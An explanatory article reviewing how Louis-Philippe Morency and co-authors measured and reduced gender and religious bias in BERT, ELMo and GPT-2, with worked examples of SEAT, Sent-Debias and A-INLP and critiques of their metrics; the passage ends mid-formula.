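# How Louis-Philippe Morency and his co-authors measured social bias in pretrained models, and the limits of those measures

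## What did the papers count as social bias, and which groups did they compare?

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model handles text about different groups of people, and it usually comes from the model's training text. For instance, a model may give the word "doctor" a higher probability after "he worked as a" than after "she worked as a". Between 2020 and 2023, Louis-Philippe Morency, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote three papers that measure such differences and try to reduce them.

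Social bias is a small part of Morency's work. He leads the university's Multimodal Communication and Machine Learning Laboratory, and his research centres on multimodal machine learning, according to the University of Colorado's profile page, *Louis-Philippe Morency*. The field combines different kinds of data, such as speech and video, which he uses to analyse how people communicate. His page in DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, is also titled *Louis-Philippe Morency* and lists 276 conference and workshop papers. Its entries up to early 2025 include no title on social bias after the third of the three papers. In 2023 he was also one of 450 contributors to *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a collection of 204 language-model tests, some of which concern social bias.

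### The three papers

Paul Pu Liang, also of Carnegie Mellon, led the first two. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT and ELMo, two models that convert sentences into numbers for other programs to use. Researchers already had methods for removing bias from the numbers that represent single words, and Liang and his co-authors developed one for whole sentences, called Sent-Debias. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-2, which generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and proposed A-INLP, a method applied during generation. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training BERT further on as few as ten altered examples could reduce gender bias.

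Morency is listed last on the 2020 and 2023 papers, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, and third of four on the 2021 paper. The papers don't list who contributed which ideas, apart from a note in the 2023 paper that marks Atishay Jain and Praneetha Vaddamanu as equal contributors. The choice of groups and words can therefore be credited only to each team as a whole.

### Models, embeddings and templates

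Developers train a pretrained model on a large amount of general text before anyone adapts it to a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Training the models of that period took hundreds of machines several weeks, so all three teams looked for ways to correct a finished model instead of building a new one.

Inside the model, a word or sentence takes the form of an embedding, a list of numbers. The version of BERT that Liang and colleagues used in 2020 gives each sentence 768 of them. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions, where texts with related uses tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows, u and v, agree in direction:

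cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The bottom divides that sum by the lengths of the arrows, so that only their directions affect the value. The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. If sentences about women have a higher cosine similarity to sentences about art than sentences about men do, a researcher can record the difference as an association between women and art.

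Researchers put group words into sentences by using templates, which have a slot for the word. Some templates are invented, such as "This is a ...". The 2020 and 2021 teams also took real sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews, and swapped the group word in each.

The papers use three kinds of test. Association tests, including the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), measure whether sentences about one group lie closer to concepts such as careers or science than sentences about another group do. Stereotype-preference tests measure how often the model favours a stereotypical wording over a counterpart. The papers use two of these, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and the ideal score on both is 50%. To test generated text, researchers change the group word in an opening such as "The woman was known for" and compare how the model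 continues each version.

### Bias as a difference between groups

The three teams defined bias differently. The 2020 team defined it as a difference in association, so an unbiased model would place two sets of concepts, such as technical and caring professions, equally close to male and female words. The 2021 team described representational biases as harmful biases that result from stereotyping and spread negative generalisations about a group. Under their broader working definition, a model is biased if its predictions for the next word, or the tone of its finished sentences, differ significantly when someone swaps the group word. Thakur and colleagues hid the gendered words in a text, had BERT fill them in, and measured bias as the difference between its confidence in the male and the female word.

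These working definitions all measure differences, which are not necessarily prejudices. In 2020, Liang and his co-authors gave the example "she gave birth to me", where nobody should want to remove gender, and Thakur and colleagues mention a sentence about a woman who needs a gynaecologist. Neither team solved this problem. Liang's team found it too hard to separate neutral sentences from gendered ones, so they removed the gender component from every sentence when they tested their corrected models on ordinary tasks.

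### Gender and religion as word lists

A program cannot swap "gender" in a sentence. It can swap "he" for "she", and so the researchers needed lists. The 2020 team used ten male and female pairs. Three are pronouns (he/she, his/her, himself/herself) and two are family terms (son/daughter, father/mother). The others are boy/girl, man/woman, guy/gal, male/female and one pair of first names, John/Mary. For religion they used six triples:

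| What the words name | Jewish | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The religion | Judaism | Christianity | Islam |
| Its followers | Jews | Christians | Muslims |
| The adjective | Jewish | Christian | Muslim |
| A scripture | Torah | Bible | Quran |
| A place of worship | synagogue | church | mosque |
| A religious leader | rabbi | priest | imam |

Liang and colleagues kept the same pairs and triples in 2021. They tuned the length of the list, trying between one and fifteen entries, and chose ten for gender and six for religion because those numbers performed best in validation. That is a reasonable way to choose an engineering parameter, but it does not show that ten pairs represent gender well. Thakur and colleagues dropped religion and took a fixed list of gendered words from earlier research.

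Such lists are practical because they are short, public and easy for another team to reuse, whereas the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Swapping one word also gives a controlled comparison, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Even a short list can match many words in ordinary text. In 100 samples from a Wikipedia dataset, Thakur and colleagues' list matched 1,028 words on average. They also warned that their measure of bias is sensitive to the list.

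### Do the words differ only in the group?

In 2020 Liang and colleagues required the words in each pair or triple to have an equivalent meaning except for the group attribute. Any change in the embedding when one word is swapped for another comes from gender or religion alone only if the words have no other difference in meaning.

"Synagogue, church, mosque" meets the requirement in some sentences. All three are places of worship, and "they walked past the church" still works with either of the other words. But "church" is also the name of an institution, as in "church and state" or "the Catholic Church", and English does not use "synagogue" or "mosque" that way. Other triples have similar problems. The Torah, in the narrow sense, is five books that the Christian Bible also contains, and many Protestant denominations have ministers but no priests.

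The words also differ in how common they are. When the 2021 team searched 948,573 sentences for usable contexts, they found 15,162 for gender and only 1,176 for religion, and nearly half of the religious ones contained "church". Similar training text would give a model far more examples of Christianity's vocabulary than of the other two religions', and a rare word can change the score even when no stereotype is involved. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests, recommends reporting word frequencies alongside perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, because rare words and spelling variants affect it. This warning applies most to the 2023 paper, where the model has to predict the group word itself.

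"John" and "Mary" are a weaker pair than "he" and "she" for comparing genders, because the names also carry a language, a culture and a religious history. The 2021 team's results hint at this. The team ranked words by how strongly each one points towards a group. With GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, "mary" was among the top 100 words for Christianity. It was missing from the top 100 for women, but this proves little, since "she" and "woman" were missing too. With GPT-2's embeddings, "mary" moved to the female list.

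The 2023 word list also pairs the names Will and May. Both are common English verbs, and the version of BERT in that study ignores capital letters, so the name "Will" and the verb "will" are identical as input. Thakur and colleagues reported an average confidence gap of 0.316 for this pair on StereoSet, second only to "he" and "she" at 0.317 and well above "boy" and "girl" at 0.219. Some of that gap probably reflects English grammar, but the published averages do not separate the names from the verbs.

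Even the pronouns do not match perfectly. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so a mechanical swap from female to male can turn "they met her" into "they met his". In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Liang and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not ensure that their sets of embeddings differed only in gender or religion. When they removed the group information, they also removed some of the surrounding meaning.

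### Who is missing

All three teams compared only men and women, though they recognised that gender is not binary. The 2020 and 2021 papers acknowledge this limit of the binary in a footnote citing Brian Larson's 2017 article on the ethics of using gender as a variable in language-processing research. The 2020 team justified the comparison by saying that it followed existing research, but this does not settle what "gender" means in the measurement. The ten word pairs mix grammatical gender, the sex implied by a word like "father", and the identity of the person in the sentence.

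Because of this omission, a model could also get a perfect score by giving identical predictions after "he" and "she", even if it handled the pronoun "ze" badly. Thakur and colleagues wrote that their list lacked "ze/hir" and that they had not come across a list that included such pronouns. One of their methods replaces "he" with "they", treating "they" as a word without gender, although some non-binary people use it as their own pronoun.

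For religion, the method has only Jewish, Christian and Muslim directions, so it can place words about people outside these religions only under one of the three. The 2021 rankings place "atheism" among the top words for Christianity. In the GPT-2 version, "atheist" appears there as well, while "Sikh" appears among the top words for Islam. The list for Islam also contains "pakistan", "saudi" and "arab", so the measured attribute is partly nationality and ethnicity.

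Race is the most obvious gap. Liang and his co-authors mention it in the opening lines of their 2020 and 2021 papers, and the 2020 team took its measure for more than two groups from earlier work that covered race, but neither paper reports a result for it. None of the three papers tests combinations such as Muslim women or Black men. Adding up separate scores for gender and religion does not show how a model treats such groups. The 2021 team cited research on these combinations, but when training the classifier behind A-INLP, they even discarded sentences with sensitive words from more than one class, such as those that mention both Christians and Muslims.

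Other researchers covered more social groups. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built BBQ, a question-answering test that covers nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. Researchers at Meta assembled a list of more than 500 terms across a dozen dimensions. A longer list covers more people, but it doesn't by itself make the terms equivalent to one another.

All of the papers' tests are in English, and the 2020 team noted that bias can take other forms in other languages, especially those with grammatical gender. Some word pairs would also be lost in translation. Three of the ten gender pairs would each become a single word in Filipino, which has no separate pronouns for "he" and "she". Researchers have since adapted CrowS-Pairs to Filipino, and *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025) uses that version to score models for bias about gender and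 sexuality. In 2021 Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their definitions largely reflect "only one perception of biases", which might not hold for other cultures, regions or periods.

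## Can bias be read from the geometry of sentence embeddings?

The 2020 paper assumes that embeddings of sentences about men and women differ mainly along a few directions. If they do, a researcher can measure bias by comparing angles between embeddings and reduce it by removing those directions. Liang and colleagues measured bias with SEAT and removed the directions with Sent-Debias, so their results depend on how well SEAT measures bias and how well the assumption holds.

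### How SEAT turns angles into a score

May, Wang and colleagues introduced SEAT in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). They adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 and modeled on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. To test sentences instead of words, they wrote short templates with little meaning of their own and inserted each word into them, so the score should mostly reflect the word.

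Each test needs four sets of sentences. X and Y represent two groups, such as men and women, and A and B represent two concepts, such as career and family. For every group sentence w, the researcher calculates how much closer it lies to one concept than to the other:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size d compares the two groups on this difference:

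d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an invented example with two sentences per group:

| Sentence | Mean similarity to career | Mean similarity to family | Difference s |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is here. | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| This is a man. | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| She is here. | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| This is a woman. | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

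The male sentences average 0.04 and the female ones −0.04, a gap of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.05, so d = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6. That is close to 2, the maximum this formula allows for groups of equal size, even though the cosines differ by only a few hundredths. If all four differences were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.6. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, regardless of how far apart they are.

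To test significance, a program repeatedly reshuffles the group sentences into two new sets and counts how often their gap is larger than the real one. The test is one-sided, so a strong association in the unexpected direction, such as women with careers, gives a large negative d but never counts as significant.

### How Sent-Debias finds and removes a direction

Sent-Debias searches the five text collections for the word pairs and triples described above. For example, a spoken review in one collection includes a sentence about someone's family being "incredibly confused", which works with either "his" or "her". The model converts both versions into embeddings.

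Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. Liang and colleagues set out the calculation for single words in the appendix to the 2021 paper. They first subtract each pair's average from both of its embeddings, which removes what the two words share. If "he" were (5, 1) and "she" were (1, 1), the average would be (3, 1), and subtracting it would leave (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The remaining variation is all along the first axis, so the analysis would return the direction (1, 0). With real embeddings, the differences do not all lie along one direction, and researchers keep the first few directions as the bias subspace.

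The last step removes from each sentence embedding h its component along every direction v in the subspace:

h′ = h − Σ (h · v) v

Suppose the subspace is the single direction (1, 0) and a sentence has the embedding (3, 4). The component along (1, 0) is 3, so the method subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). After this step, sentence embeddings can differ only along the other directions.

The method assumes that a subspace estimated from a sample of sentences also fits other sentences. Liang and colleagues hypothesised that more varied templates would give a subspace that generalises better, so they took their templates from real text.

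### The 2020 results for gender

The team ran six gender tests, comparing men and women on career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. Each comparison was run once with first names and once with general terms for men and women. Debiasing lowered BERT's average absolute effect size from 0.354 to 0.256. A version that estimated the subspace from simple templates lowered it only to 0.298. This favours using real text, since SEAT's own sentences resemble the simple templates, which might have given the templates an advantage.

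The team also corrected BERT's word embeddings one by one and averaged them into sentence embeddings. These scored 0.861, much worse than uncorrected BERT. The team concluded that correcting words is not enough. But their comparison has no score for the same averages before correction, so the averaging may explain part of the result.

Sent-Debias increased the measured bias on one of the six tests. The association between general gender terms and career or family went from +0.108 to −0.437, so it reversed direction and became about four times as large.

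The results were also weaker after BERT was trained further for a particular task. Liang and colleagues published the six scores for each of these models and for ELMo. The averages in the table below, except those in the first row, are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Tests that moved closer to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.354 | 0.256 | 5 of 6 |
| BERT trained to rate film reviews | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 |
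| BERT trained to judge grammar | 0.181 | 0.218 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT trained on question answering | 0.365 | 0.322 | 4 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 4 of 6 |

Of the 30 scores, 18 improved, which fits the team's statement that the method reduced bias on most tests. But the average score for the grammar model rose, and ELMo's hardly changed. The team also had to estimate a new subspace after each round of task training, because the old one no longer applied.

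In two further experiments, the team varied the number and source of the templates. They first divided 13,750 Wikipedia templates into five equal parts and estimated the subspace from every combination of parts. With more templates, the average effect size fell and varied less between combinations, although these gains soon levelled off for the question-answering model. The team then kept the number of templates at 1,080 but drew them from one to four text collections. Using more collections also lowered the average effect size.

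### The religion score and its scale

SEAT compares two groups at a time, so for three religions Liang and colleagues used MAC, a score Thomas Manzini and colleagues developed for word embeddings in 2019. MAC averages the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between group terms and words linked to stereotypes. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 is the least biased score because the two sets are then at right angles on average.

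Sent-Debias moved all three reported scores towards 1. BERT went from 0.035 to 0.379, the film-review model from 1.200 to 1.000, and the grammar model from 0.243 to 0.757.

In one place, the paper's text contradicts this scale by describing BERT's change from 0.035 to 1.200, after training on film reviews, as an increase in bias. On the scale printed with the results, bias fell, because the distance from 1 shrank from 0.965 to 0.200. The same mistake appears in the passage's account of the grammar model's change from 0.035 to 0.243. The passage also quotes gender scores that do not match the results table. For example, it gives BERT's starting score on the mathematics and arts test as 0.542, but the table has 0.253. Liang and colleagues' code page for the project lists no correction. The table is more reliable, since its scale follows from how MAC works.

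The authors used the misread numbers to warn that task training can amplify bias. Their gender results support that warning even without those numbers, because training on film reviews raised the association between first names and mathematics or arts from 0.254 to 1.153.

MAC can misrepresent differences between groups because it averages over them. If one religion had a distance of 0.8 from the stereotype words and another had 1.2, MAC would be 1, the ideal score. BERT's score of 0.035 means that the embeddings of religious and stereotype sentences pointed in almost the same direction. A model that gave nearly all sentences similar embeddings would get such a score even if it treated every religion alike.

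### Doubts about the test itself

May and colleagues were sceptical of SEAT from the start. They ran it on seven sentence encoders, including BERT and ELMo, and some results made little sense. The tests of whether men are associated with mathematics and with science should give similar results, since both contrast a technical subject with the arts. For BERT, the mathematics result was highly significant (p = 0.00001) and the science result was not (p = 0.14). For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the pattern was reversed (p = 0.89 for mathematics and p = 0.0001 for science).

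They also found an odd pattern in ELMo's results on three tests that compared how European American and African American names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Each test used smaller word sets than the last, which should make an association harder to detect, but ELMo's p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

The study also included a control with no social content, which tested whether BERT associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects. With whole sentences, BERT showed the association clearly, with an effect size of 0.62. With single words, the effect size was 0.22 and not significant. Since the single-word test can miss an association this familiar, its failure to find a gender bias is weak evidence that none exists.

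May and colleagues suggested two explanations. The templates may have more meaning for the model than for people, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how these models represent similarity. They warned against treating the average significant effect size as an absolute measure of bias. The drop from 0.354 to 0.256 therefore does not mean that 28% of BERT's gender bias disappeared. May and colleagues also stressed that SEAT can show that bias is present but not that it is absent, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for SEAT and MAC in their limitations section.

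### Is there one gender direction?

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that methods of this kind hide gender bias in word embeddings without removing it. After the correction, words with similar stereotypes still clustered together. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose sentences with male stereotypes lie near (3, 4) and those with female stereotypes near (−3, −4). Deleting the direction (1, 0) moves them to near (0, 4) and (0, −4). The measured gender component is now zero for both groups, but they still differ in the second number.

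In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020), Francisco Vargas and Ryan Cotterell tested whether gender lies along straight directions by building a version of the method that allows curved structures. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias in word embeddings well. This is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's finding, because a linear subspace can have more directions than a method removes. Sentence embeddings could be different, though.

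The 2021 paper contains the best evidence on sentences from Morency's co-authors. Liang and colleagues found that a subspace was much harder to estimate from whole contexts than from single words, and that the results varied more. This weakens the assumption behind Sent-Debias, which had relied on a subspace built from whole contexts a year earlier.

GPT-2's embeddings also gave a less accurate subspace than GloVe's, especially for religion. The words that pointed most strongly towards "male" included "the", "in" and "of", which the team had to filter out. "Cheese" and "glitter" appeared among the top words for Judaism, and "protein" and "module" among those for Islam. The team therefore used GloVe to decide which words were sensitive, even though it wanted to correct GPT-2. This introduced other errors, because GloVe's vocabulary lacks many of the word fragments that GPT-2 uses.

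The classifiers in the 2021 paper also test whether one subspace fits all sentences. Liang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the group from a text's embedding, with three possible answers. After training on simple templates, it was right 91.4% of the time on similar templates but only 53.6% on real text. Adding real sentences and fragments to the training data raised accuracy on real text to 63.7%. Embeddings of ordinary prose evidently separate the groups in ways that templates such as "The woman worked as" do not capture.

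The team trained a classifier, deleted the information it relied on, and repeated this 80 times for gender and 50 times for religion. By the end, classification accuracy was around 33%, the same as guessing. More rounds removed more of the bias information but also made the language model worse. So many rounds should not have been necessary if gender occupied one or two directions.

### The independent retest

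Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested Sent-Debias against four other methods. Two train the model further, one on text with the group words swapped and the other with more of the network randomly switched off. A third, INLP, is the repeated train-and-delete process that A-INLP is based on. The fourth, Self-Debias, lowers the probability of words that the model would choose if asked for discriminatory text.

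Meade and colleagues found that Sent-Debias lowered BERT's average SEAT effect size for gender by 30%, close to the 28% in the original 2020 paper. But their average for uncorrected BERT was much higher, at 0.620 compared with 0.354 in the original paper. Both teams used the same size of BERT, in the version that ignores capitalization.

| SEAT test, BERT before correction | Liang and colleagues (2020) | Meade and colleagues |
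|---|---|---|
| Names, career/family | 0.477 | 0.931 |
| General terms, career/family | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| General terms, mathematics/arts | 0.253 | −0.124 |
| Names, mathematics/arts | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| General terms, science/arts | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| Names, science/arts | 0.636 | 0.858 |

The choice of sentence embedding may explain the gap. BERT produces an embedding for every token, and researchers have to turn these into one. The 2020 team used BERT's built-in summary, which comes from a special token at the start of the text. Meade and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens, but they describe this choice only for the debiasing step and do not discuss why their baseline is higher. Their printed effect-size formula also has a different denominator from May and colleagues' formula, which would change the scores if their software used it. Neither explanation is confirmed, but in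 either case a SEAT score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

Sent-Debias repeated one of its original failures by overshooting zero on general terms for career and family, where the score went from 0.090 to −0.298. This happened even though Meade and colleagues used more than 50 gender pairs, compared with the 2020 team's ten, and took their sentences only from Wikipedia.

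They also extended the test to race and to GPT-2, and added the two stereotype-preference tests, where the ideal score is 50%. The table gives the scores before and after Sent-Debias.

| Model and attribute | SEAT average | StereoSet (%) | CrowS-Pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 → 0.434 | 60.28 → 59.37 | 57.25 → 52.29 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 → 0.612 | 57.03 → 57.78 | 62.33 → 62.72 |
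| BERT, religion | 0.492 → 0.439 | 59.70 → 58.73 | 62.86 → 63.81 |
| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 → 0.251 | 62.65 → 56.05 | 56.87 → 56.11 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 → 0.421 | 58.90 → 56.43 | 59.69 → 55.43 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 → 0.547 | 63.26 → 59.62 | 62.86 → 35.24 |

The SEAT and StereoSet results conflict most clearly for gender in GPT-2. Sent-Debias more than doubled the bias measured by SEAT but removed about half of the StereoSet score's excess over 50%. Meade and colleagues mainly blamed SEAT, arguing that its reliability was in question because none of its six tests had found significant gender bias in the original GPT-2. Sent-Debias therefore had little measured bias to reduce, and none of the six scores was significant afterwards either. The largest in magnitude, −0.667, ran against the stereotype, and the one-sided test cannot detect bias in that direction.

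The StereoSet improvement does not clearly show that Sent-Debias worked either. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30.2 to 65.5 after Sent-Debias, which means it had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. A model that chose between the two options at random would score a perfect 50%, as Meade and colleagues point out, so a model may move towards 50% simply because it has become worse at language. This explanation is unlikely for BERT, whose equivalent score barely changed (4.469 to 4.483), but BERT's StereoSet improvement for gender was under one percentage point.

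CrowS-Pairs is limited by its small size. It contains only 105 examples about religion, so GPT-2's fall from 62.86% to 35.24% means that it preferred the stereotypical sentence in 37 cases, down from 66. The corrected model was further from 50% than the original, but below it rather than above.

Among the methods that SEAT can score, INLP did best for gender in BERT, with an average of 0.204. Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall because it most consistently improved scores on the two stereotype-preference tests. SEAT cannot measure its effect because Self-Debias leaves the embeddings unchanged.

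Race, which the 2020 and 2021 papers had left out of their results, was the hardest bias for Sent-Debias to reduce in BERT. The SEAT average barely changed, and both stereotype-preference scores got slightly worse. The word list may be partly responsible, because it has only six triples and they include "africa, america, china" as well as "black, white, asian". The subspace therefore probably captures geography as well as race.

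## How did the papers measure bias in generated text and word choice?

In 2021, Liang and colleagues measured bias in GPT-2's output as well as in its embeddings, because readers see only the generated text. They turned their working definition of bias into two measures.

### Local and global bias

Local bias is a difference in the next word. After any opening, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The team swapped the group word, such as "man" for "woman", and measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities, p and q, were. They used two standard formulas, in which the sums run over the whole vocabulary:

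KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(w) q(w)))

The first is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the second is the Hellinger distance, which the paper writes in squared form. Both are 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The KL divergence has no upper limit and depends on which group comes first, while the Hellinger distance never exceeds 1 and is the same in either order.

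SEAT needs lists of careers or traits, but these formulas cover every word the model could generate, so they also count harmless differences. For example, a good model gives "he" a higher probability after "The man said that" than after "The woman said that", and this raises the local bias score just as a stereotype would.

Global bias is a difference in the tone of finished sentences. GPT-2 completes both openings, and a separate program, g, scores the two sentences:

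global bias = |g(sentence 1) − g(sentence 2)|

The team scored the text for sentiment, which is how positive the language is overall, and regard, which is how favourably a sentence presents the group. A cheerful sentence about a woman who loves cleaning up after her husband could have positive sentiment but low regard. The results depend on the scoring program, which may have its own biases, and on chance, because GPT-2 picks words at random according to their probabilities. The team attributed the uneven pattern in their global results to this randomness.

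### Why a low bias score is not enough

Liang and colleagues gave the example of a model completing the sentence "The man performing surgery on a patient is a". The model may favour "doctor" because of "man", which is a stereotype, or because of "surgery", which is useful knowledge. A correction should remove the link between "man" and "doctor" but keep the link between "surgery" and "doctor".

The probabilities in this table are invented. All other words share the remaining probability, and the calculation treats them as one word.

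| Model | "Doctor" after man / woman | "Nurse" after man / woman | KL | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Correction A | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction B | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections get a perfect local bias score, but correction B loses the association between surgeons and doctors. To catch such failures, the team also checked whether the word that came next in the source text kept a high probability in both versions. In this example, "doctor" has a probability of 0.45 under correction A and 0.02 under B.

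They also used KL divergence to measure how far the corrected model had moved from the original on the same opening. For the "man" opening, the divergence was 0.10 for correction A and 1.02 for B. The drawback of this check is that the original model is biased, so any useful correction must move away from it.

At each step, A-INLP, the team's correction method, mixes GPT-2's usual next-word probabilities with a second set based on a context without the group information. A weight α controls the mix, where 0 leaves GPT-2 unchanged and 1 uses only the second set. The team either fixed α in advance or let the method raise it when many of the likely next words were sensitive. Higher fixed values gradually reduced bias but made the model worse at predicting text.

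### From templates to real sentences

Earlier tests of generated text used short templates such as "The woman worked as". Two later studies showed how much a score can depend on the wording of such templates. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh manually reworded templates from four existing tests. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions, and the researchers ran them on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

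One test counted how many character traits the model linked more strongly to men than to women:

| Template | Positive traits linked to men (%) | Negative traits linked to men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| [Person] is [trait] | 21.74 | 21.10 |
| [Person] was [trait] | 66.52 | 70.96 |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09 | 2.74 |

Changing only the tense made a model that had mostly linked traits to women link them mostly to men. Rewording had a smaller effect in a test of whether the model rated sentences about men as more positive. In that test, 13 of the 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion from the original, and in nine of these a significant bias towards men disappeared.

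In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that wording can also change which model looks less biased. They altered two gender tests in ways that should not matter, for instance by adding a clause or replacing a verb with a synonym. In one test, changing sentences such as "the doctor bought a bagel" to "the doctor did not buy a bagel" cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and reversed its ranking against RoBERTa.

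Liang and colleagues had already improved on templates by collecting 16,338 contexts from real text. Averaging over many sentences makes a score less dependent on any one phrase, and these sentences have natural lengths and structures, at least before the swap. Their classifier lost much of its accuracy on real text when it was trained on templates, which supports the decision to use real text.

The real contexts still have problems. The team measured bias on a sample of 100 contexts per group, and the word "church" appears often in the religious ones. The contexts also still rely on word lists and mechanical swaps. Selvam and colleagues point out that even tests built from naturally occurring text usually assume some fixed structure, and they think these assumptions are why scores are so fragile.

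The paper's best-known numbers also don't come from these contexts. Liang and colleagues show the real-text results mainly as plots of bias against prediction quality. Their results tables use StereoSet and generated sentences, and the published examples of those sentences all start from short templates.

### How much did GPT-2 improve?

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, asked crowdworkers in the United States to write sentences about 321 terms for social groups and professions. Each test offers a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one, as in "Girls tend to be more soft/determined/fish than boys". The stereotype score is the percentage of tests in which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, averaged over the terms. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. A third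 score combines the two:

combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A perfect model scores 100, and one that answers at random scores 50.

The table compares GPT-2 with the best A-INLP result on each StereoSet topic and with ratings by five people. The ratings cover religion only.

| Measure | Ideal | GPT-2 | With A-INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score, religion | 50 | 58.02 | 49.98 |
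| StereoSet stereotype score, gender | 50 | 62.67 | 60.56 |
| Fairness rated by people (1 to 5) | 5 | 3.93 | 4.00 |
| Difference in rated fairness between groups | 0 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On StereoSet, A-INLP removed almost all of the measured religious bias but only about a sixth of the gender bias. The language modelling score hardly changed for religion (88.46 to 88.55) and fell slightly for gender (93.28 to 91.68), so worse predictions do not explain the drop in religious bias. But StereoSet has only 12 religious terms, compared with 40 for gender. Nadeem and colleagues made only a quarter of the terms public, which would be about three religious terms if they released the same share of each topic. The religion score therefore covers a small part of how people write about religion.

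The regard scores for gender also improved overall. For openings about how much people respect someone, the gap between men and women in the share of negative sentences fell from 0.160 to 0.003. For openings about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, though the gap in positive sentences grew from 0.004 to 0.012.

### What can five raters show?

Human raters saw a much smaller improvement than the StereoSet scores suggest. Average fairness rose by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving fewer than two sentences in every hundred from the lowest rating to the highest. The difference between groups fell more clearly, by about 20%, but a model that insulted every religion equally would score a perfect 0 on this measure.

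Liang and colleagues chose five raters who differed in age, gender, race and religion. Such a panel can spot blatant stereotypes, and the raters gave the lowest fairness rating to a sentence about a Muslim known for "extremist activities and acts of terrorism". But five people cannot represent the views of whole religious communities. The paper does not report how many sentences they rated, how often they agreed or how uncertain the averages are, so a rise of 0.07 could be due to chance.

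The clarity ratings are also hard to interpret. They stayed near the maximum, at 4.97 before correction and 4.93 after, but the raters gave the top clarity rating to a sentence that makes little sense, in which a Jew was "regarded as extremist by Communism's naturalistic attitude".

An independent test found a much larger drop in text quality. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) compared A-INLP with several other methods, including its own new method. Three people rated 200 samples from each of three models. With A-INLP, rated bias fell from 3.60 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but fluency fell from 4.03 to 2.03.

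The automatic scores for gender in that study were mixed. The sentiment gap between groups fell from 2.84 to 1.77, but the regard gap fell only from 3.74 to 3.61. The Hellinger distance, multiplied by 100, rose from 15.24 to 16.16, so local bias got slightly worse by a measure that Liang and colleagues had used. The study's researchers had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and their prompts and settings differed from the originals. Even so, the halved fluency is hard to reconcile with the claim that A-INLP keeps text clear.

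Local and global scores also diverged for a different correction method. The method in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024) improved the global bias and stereotype scores but not the Hellinger distance.

### Word choice in the 2023 paper

Thakur and colleagues combined BERT's confidence, f, in the female and male word for each hidden gendered word into one total:

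total confidence difference = |Σ (f(female word) − f(male word))|

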